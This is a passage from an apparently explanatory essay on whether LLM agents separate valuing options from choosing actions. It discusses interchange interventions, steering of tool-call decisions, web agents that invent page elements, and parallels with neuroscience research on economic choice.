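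| Run | Chance of cancelling | Expected loss | Extra cost of refundable ticket | Ticket bought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | $20 | $50 | Nonrefundable |
| B | 30% | $60 | $80 | Nonrefundable |
| A with the belief from B | 30% | $60 | $50 | Refundable (predicted) |

The researcher takes the state that seems to hold the belief in run B and copies it into run A. The stage model predicts that the agent will now buy a refundable ticket, which it did in neither original run. If the copied state held a finished choice, the agent would still buy a nonrefundable ticket.

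Researchers repeat such swaps over many pairs of a base input $b$ and a source input $s$. Let $N$ be the network, $h$ the swapped state, $M$ the stage model and $P$ the matching variable in it. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps for which the two agree:

$$\mathrm{IIA}=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(b,s)\in D}\mathbf{1}\big[N(b;\,h\leftarrow h(s))=M(b;\,P\leftarrow P(s))\big]$$

A score of 100% means that the stage model is an exact abstraction of the network, as *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) explains, and a lower score means that it is only an approximate one. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) describes a version in which the state doesn't have to be a particular set of neurons. This version transforms the activations, for example by rotating them, then swaps some of the new coordinates and reverses the transformation.

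In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if the transformation can be arbitrarily complicated, any network matches any algorithm under fairly weak assumptions. They also matched an algorithm to a language model with random weights, with 100% accuracy, on a task that requires picking the right name to complete a sentence. The model couldn't do the task, so the structure the test found must have come from the transformation. Restricting the transformation to linear maps avoids this problem but assumes that networks store information linearly. Sutter and colleagues also found that simpler transformations could match a model as its training progressed. A stage model is therefore more convincing if a simple transformation fits the trained network and fails on an untrained copy.

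In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) looked for stages in a very simple case. They trained GPT-2 small, an old model with 12 layers, to add three numbers from 1 to 10. Up to layer 4, swaps could change each number separately, so the model hadn't added anything yet. At layer 11, only the total was left. In between, the best partial description was that the model had added the first two numbers but not the third, and this was right for only some of the swaps. The beginning and end of the computation were clear, but there was no layer at which one step had finished on every input and the next hadn't begun.

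### Tool calls that pass through one position

An agent's decision can still pass through a narrow point. In *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, Gong, Han and colleagues (2026) studied how Qwen3-8B, a 36-layer model, decides whether to call a tool. They wrote pairs of coding requests that differed in one verb, such as "write" and "discuss". They kept 500 pairs in which the model began a tool call in response to one request and ordinary text in response to the other, so its first token revealed the decision. They set 200 of these pairs aside for testing.

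They then copied the activations at the last token of the prompt from the "write" run into the "discuss" run. At layer 24, this made the model call the tool on 100% of the held-out prompts. Copying at the final layer would give 100% in any model, because that state alone determines the next token. But about a third of the layers come after layer 24, and they could have attended to the word "discuss" and reversed the change.

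The average difference between the two kinds of run gave a direction for steering the model. Adding it to the "discuss" runs always started a tool call, and subtracting it from the "write" runs always prevented one. After Gong and colleagues adjusted its length, it also controlled every test decision about web searches, database queries and emails. It was weaker in long customer-service conversations with 16 to 43 tools, where it stopped 37% of the calls the model would have made and started calls in 70% of the turns where the model would have replied in text. A random direction of the same length changed at most 1.5% of decisions.

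The decision whether to call a tool passes through a small part of the network's state, at least in prompts chosen for a clean contrast, but the computation that produces it is spread more widely. Gong and colleagues identified features that suppress tool calls when the request is to discuss something. Switching off the five strongest raised the rate of calls from 0% to only 25.5%, and the researchers needed many individual components to reproduce the decision faithfully.

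It's also unclear which stage the direction belongs to. Some of the suppressing features seem to signal that a tool isn't needed, which would be part of valuation, but the direction could equally represent the finished choice. A researcher could apply Sternberg's criterion by telling the model that every call costs money. If the direction represents only the need for a tool, the model should call less often while its state along that direction stays the same. If the direction represents the choice, that state should change too.

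### Invented page elements

The web agent that Aghzal and colleagues studied is a harder case. A probe could predict its invented actions with an AUC of 0.80, and steering corrected 85% of them, but editing particular components repaired at most 8.9%. Aghzal and colleagues attribute these results to the failure of three assumptions that interpretability methods usually make.

One assumption is that a few parts of the network are responsible for a behaviour. Aghzal and colleagues tested this by editing sets of components. Their best edit amplified all the attention heads in layer 22 and halved the output of the feed-forward blocks, which process each token separately, in layers 22 to 24. Also amplifying the heads in layer 27 repaired fewer of the invented actions (5.9%) and spoiled 27.6% of the valid ones. Damaging single parts didn't reproduce the failure either. Amplifying one feed-forward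 block tenfold made the agent write malformed strings, whereas its natural mistakes are well-formed requests for search boxes that don't exist.

Restoring activations after scrambling the list of actions recovered up to 36 percentage points of the original answer's probability. However, this peak came in the last layer, where restoring the state at the right token brings back the answer regardless of how the model produced it. The best single attention or feed-forward layer recovered less than 8 points. These results fit a computation spread over many parts, but they don't prove it, because scaling whole components up or down is a crude repair method.

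The usual methods also assume a stable baseline, meaning a second run that differs from the first in only one respect. Gong and colleagues could get one by changing a verb. But an agent's valid and invented actions come from different pages, tasks and histories. Aghzal and colleagues tried to build matching pairs by deleting the agent's chosen action from the list. The agent then invented an action in only 38% of cases, and the two runs diverged within a step.

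The last assumption was that the agent decides at one moment. The probe already worked at the end of the prompt, and it became more accurate as the agent wrote its action. Aghzal and colleagues infer that the commitment forms earlier and grows stronger, perhaps over several steps of the run. I find this the least certain of their explanations, because a probe could reach an AUC of 0.80 by detecting pages where mistakes are likely, such as those without a search box, even if the agent hadn't decided yet.

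The two studies agree more than their main figures suggest. Both found a direction that controls behaviour, and neither could reduce the decision to a few components. They differ mainly in the decision they studied. Whether to call a tool is a yes-or-no choice that the model makes with one token, while choosing an element on a page can involve dozens of options whose names take many tokens to write.

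### Backup routes

When Aghzal and colleagues scrambled the list of actions, the agent often recovered its choice from its own history. Such a backup can hide what a part normally does. Suppose the flight agent can find the word "Seattle" in both the customer's message and its own plan. A researcher who blanks out only one of them sees no change and might conclude that it doesn't matter, although the agent would fail if both were blanked out.

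Removing one source at a time does nothing here because the agent needs only one source, whereas the repairs in the two-repair example did little separately because the agent needed both. The remedy is to test the parts together as well as one by one. With $n$ possible sources there are $2^n$ combinations, so ten sources would require 1,024 conditions, each with many reruns. In practice, a researcher has to guess which sources might replace each other.

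Backups also weaken tests of separate modifiability. If changing the valuation doesn't change action selection, the two stages may be independent, or action selection may have fallen back on a habit that produces the same actions on those inputs.

### Where to look and where to intervene

The best place to edit a fact in a language model can differ from the place where researchers locate it. Researchers had located facts with the noise-and-restore form of activation patching, then edited the weights where the effect was greatest. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) reports that edits elsewhere worked too, and that the patching results gave no insight into which layer was best for replacing a fact with a new one. In one variant of the editing task, the patching results did relate to success, but the choice of layer predicted success far better.

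One explanation is that information passes through many layers before the model answers, and an edit at any of them can replace it. A successful edit shows that editing that layer can change the answer, but not that the model stored the fact there.

Later studies found mismatches in both directions between where probes can read information and where changing it affects the output. In *Encoded Early, Used Late* (2026), a probe read a conversation partner's expertise best at layer 8, but changing the activations didn't affect the output until near layer 36. In *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (2026), which covers models that handle several kinds of input, steering usually worked best at an earlier layer than probing did. The suggested reason is that information is easiest to read once the model's answer is nearly fixed and therefore hard to change. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025)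 found both kinds of mismatch in vision models that count objects. In the middle layers, the tokens for the objects affected the answer but were hard to decode, and in the last layers they were easy to decode but had no effect.

The method of intervention matters as well. *Encoded but Not Decoded*, a 2026 study of syntax, found that steering along a probe's direction changed nothing at any strength, even at layers where patching, which replaces the whole state, did have an effect. A researcher who had only steered would have concluded that the network didn't use those layers for the task.

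Han and colleagues also swapped a model's full state at layer 20 just before its reasoning named a candidate answer. The swap often changed which candidate the model named next, but the final answer changed in only 0.5% of cases, compared with 0.3% without a swap. The result is exploratory, but it fits the failed activation edits in the grid world, where the reasoning text influenced the choice more than a few edited tokens did.

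A developer who wants to repair an agent may do better to try a small change first. *Predictive Memory Localization* (2026) compared ways of predicting whether steering would work for a given item and layer. The response to a weak trial intervention was by far the best predictor, and knowing where the information was added little. For the flight agent, the developer would slightly shift its preference for cheap tickets at several layers and measure the effect on its bookings before deciding where to apply a stronger change.

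### Do brains value their options before they choose?

Neuroscientists disagree about whether the brain has a boundary between choosing an action and preparing it. In the serial account, an animal perceives its options, values them, compares the values, and then plans the movement needed to get the option it chose. Under the competition account, the brain prepares several movements at once, and the choice emerges as one of them suppresses the others. *How action selection can be embodied* calls this second account the affordance competition hypothesis and contrasts it with a "sandwich model", in which thinking comes between perception and action.

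The accounts lead to different expectations:

| Observation | Serial account | Competition account |
|---|---|---|
| Order of signals | The brain signals the chosen good before the chosen movement | Several possible movements are active before the choice settles |
| Where the comparison takes place | In areas that represent goods, whatever movement will obtain them | In the areas that plan and guide movement |
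| Disturbing a planned movement | Changes how the animal gets what it chose | Can change what it chooses |

Chen and Stuphorn (2015), in *Sequential selection of economic good and action in medial frontal cortex*, found evidence for the serial account. They recorded neurons in monkeys that chose between gambles by moving their eyes. The neurons signalled the chosen gamble about 100 ms before they signalled the eye movement that would obtain it.

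Supporters of the competition account point to activity in motor regions. According to *Trial-Type Dependent Frames of Reference for Value Comparison*, these regions represent possible responses before the decision is complete. Christopoulos, Bonaiuto and Andersen (2015), in *A Biologically Plausible Computational Theory for Value Integration and Action Selection*, give the example of a predator chasing several prey. The value of each target changes as the animals move, so the predator has to keep deciding while it runs.

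These findings may not conflict. The gambling task let the experimenters separate the gamble from the eye movement, and it gave the monkeys no reason to revise their choice midway. In a chase, choice and movement are hard to separate, and the animal has reason to keep revising. A brain could choose before acting in the gambling task and do both together in a chase. A delay of 100 ms between two average signals also allows a good deal of overlap.

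Other researchers doubt that there is any single place or moment of choice. *Multiattribute Decision-making in Macaques Relies on Direct Attribute Comparisons* describes a distributed account in which options compete at several levels at once, including their attributes, values and the actions needed to get them. *Resynthesizing behavior through phylogenetic refinement* questions the representation stage too, arguing that what animals need is cues about which action to prioritise, so "edible" is a more basic category than "apple". If that is right, the brain's representation of the world already contains some valuation.

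Gong and colleagues' model has something in common with the competition account. When the prompt contained only the template for writing a tool call, the probability of a call was close to 100% for both neutral requests and requests to discuss. With the full instructions, it was 85% for neutral requests and 0.4% for requests to discuss. The prompt prepares an action, and the request either suppresses it or lets it through. This doesn't look much like an agent that first values both options and then compares them, though the model may not resemble a brain in other ways.

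### Valuing and comparing in small trained networks

Battista, Padoa-Schioppa and Wang (2026), in *A neural circuit framework for economic choice*, offer the best evidence that learning alone can separate valuation from choice. They used reinforcement learning to train recurrent networks of 256 artificial neurons to choose between goods. Each network received the quantity and probability of every offer, but had to learn from rewards how much each good was worth.

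After training, the researchers cut all the recurrent connections. The networks could no longer choose, but their neurons still carried information about value, and their activity tracked the product of quantity and probability better than the sum. The researchers also trained 50 networks that differed in how much one good was worth. The strength of the input connections carrying that good's quantity explained 84% of the variation in how strongly the networks favoured it. So the input connections did most of the valuation, and the recurrent connections compared the values.

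Cutting the recurrent connections removed the comparison and left the values in place, which meets only half of Sternberg's criterion. The researchers didn't change the values in a trained network to see whether the comparison stayed the same. They could strengthen the input connection for one good and check whether the network favours that good by the expected amount while choosing as consistently as before.

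The separation isn't clean inside the recurrent part, either. Some neurons signalled an offer's value early in a trial and the choice later. Silencing neurons that tracked the value of the chosen offer reduced accuracy at least as much as silencing some of the neurons that tracked the choice. The task also made separation easier, because the networks received quantity and probability as numbers, whereas a language model has to extract them from text.

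Other networks look mixed until somebody examines them in the right coordinates. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, trained recurrent networks on 11 tasks and picked two that have nothing in common. One was to respond in the opposite direction to a signal, and the other was to judge which of two signals was stronger. They then tried to find two parts of the activity such that removing either harmed only one task. They scored the results with an index that is higher when each removal harms its own task and spares the other:

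| How they divided the activity | Networks with softplus units | Networks with tanh units |
|---|---|---|
| By neuron | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| After a rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| After a more general linear map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

In the networks that used tanh to turn each neuron's input into its output, most neurons contributed similarly to both tasks. A researcher who looked only at individual neurons would therefore have missed that each task largely had its own directions in the activity.

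But a network could book flights and hotels with entirely separate parts and still mix valuing with choosing in each task, so separating tasks doesn't mean separating stages. Sternberg also distinguishes separating tasks from separating the parts of one task. Work on classifiers has a similar limit. *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks* (2026) looks for parts that correspond to classes of input, such as kinds of object in an image, rather than to stages. It defines a decomposition as meaningful if the parts are really different and preserve the network's behaviour near its decision boundary, where a small change in the input changes the answer.

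### Building, training or assuming the stages

If a network has no clear boundaries between stages, a developer can create them by splitting the decision into separate steps. One call could read the customer's message and list the facts, another could score the flights, and ordinary code could book the highest-scoring one. Li and colleagues' results with rule-based situations support this approach, because two models chose far more accurately when code applied the rules to the models' own answers.

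The extra calls take time and money, but losing information is a bigger problem. Code that receives only a list of facts can't use anything that isn't on the list. In Li and colleagues' less tidy situations, a list of correct facts helped most systems only slightly. A developer could give the last stage the whole conversation, but that stage might then ignore the scores and base its choice on something else. The log would still show the earlier stages, even though they hadn't determined the booking. Explicit stages can also depend on each other's mistakes, as the captioning system's entangled parts did.

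A developer could instead train the network to be modular. Some designs route each input through selected modules, and an actor-critic agent can have separate networks for its policy and its value estimates. Results from small networks suggest that even minor design choices affect how neurons specialise. In Saha and colleagues' experiments, 74% of neurons specialised in one of the two tasks when the network used softplus units, compared with 30% when it used tanh units. Battista and colleagues' networks, trained on five tasks at once, developed one group of neurons for all five tasks and other groups for a task with three options and a task that required memory.

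This option requires training a new model, so it can't help with an existing agent. The new model may also separate its processing by task, as happened in both of these studies, even if the developer wants it separated by stage. None of these experiments involved an LLM agent, so they don't show how much ability a large model would lose by keeping its stages apart.

The easiest option is to treat stages as a description that holds for some decisions, and to check which ones. Pîslar and colleagues do this by combining several simple models and assigning each input to the one that describes it best. They assign no internal structure to inputs that none of the models fits. Requiring higher accuracy on swaps reduces the number of inputs explained. On an arithmetic task and a logic task, the combination explained more inputs than any single model at every level of accuracy, though both tasks were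 far simpler than booking a flight.

This approach leaves some failures undiagnosed, and the developer has to repeat the check for every new model and kind of task. I think it is still the most sensible choice for existing LLM agents. Suppose a stage model of the flight agent predicts 95% of swaps on ordinary round trips but only 60% on trips with several stops. A developer could reasonably say that the agent undervalued the Seattle flight, which was part of a round trip. For a mistake on a trip with several stops, the developer would do better to try repairs directly, without naming the stage that failed.
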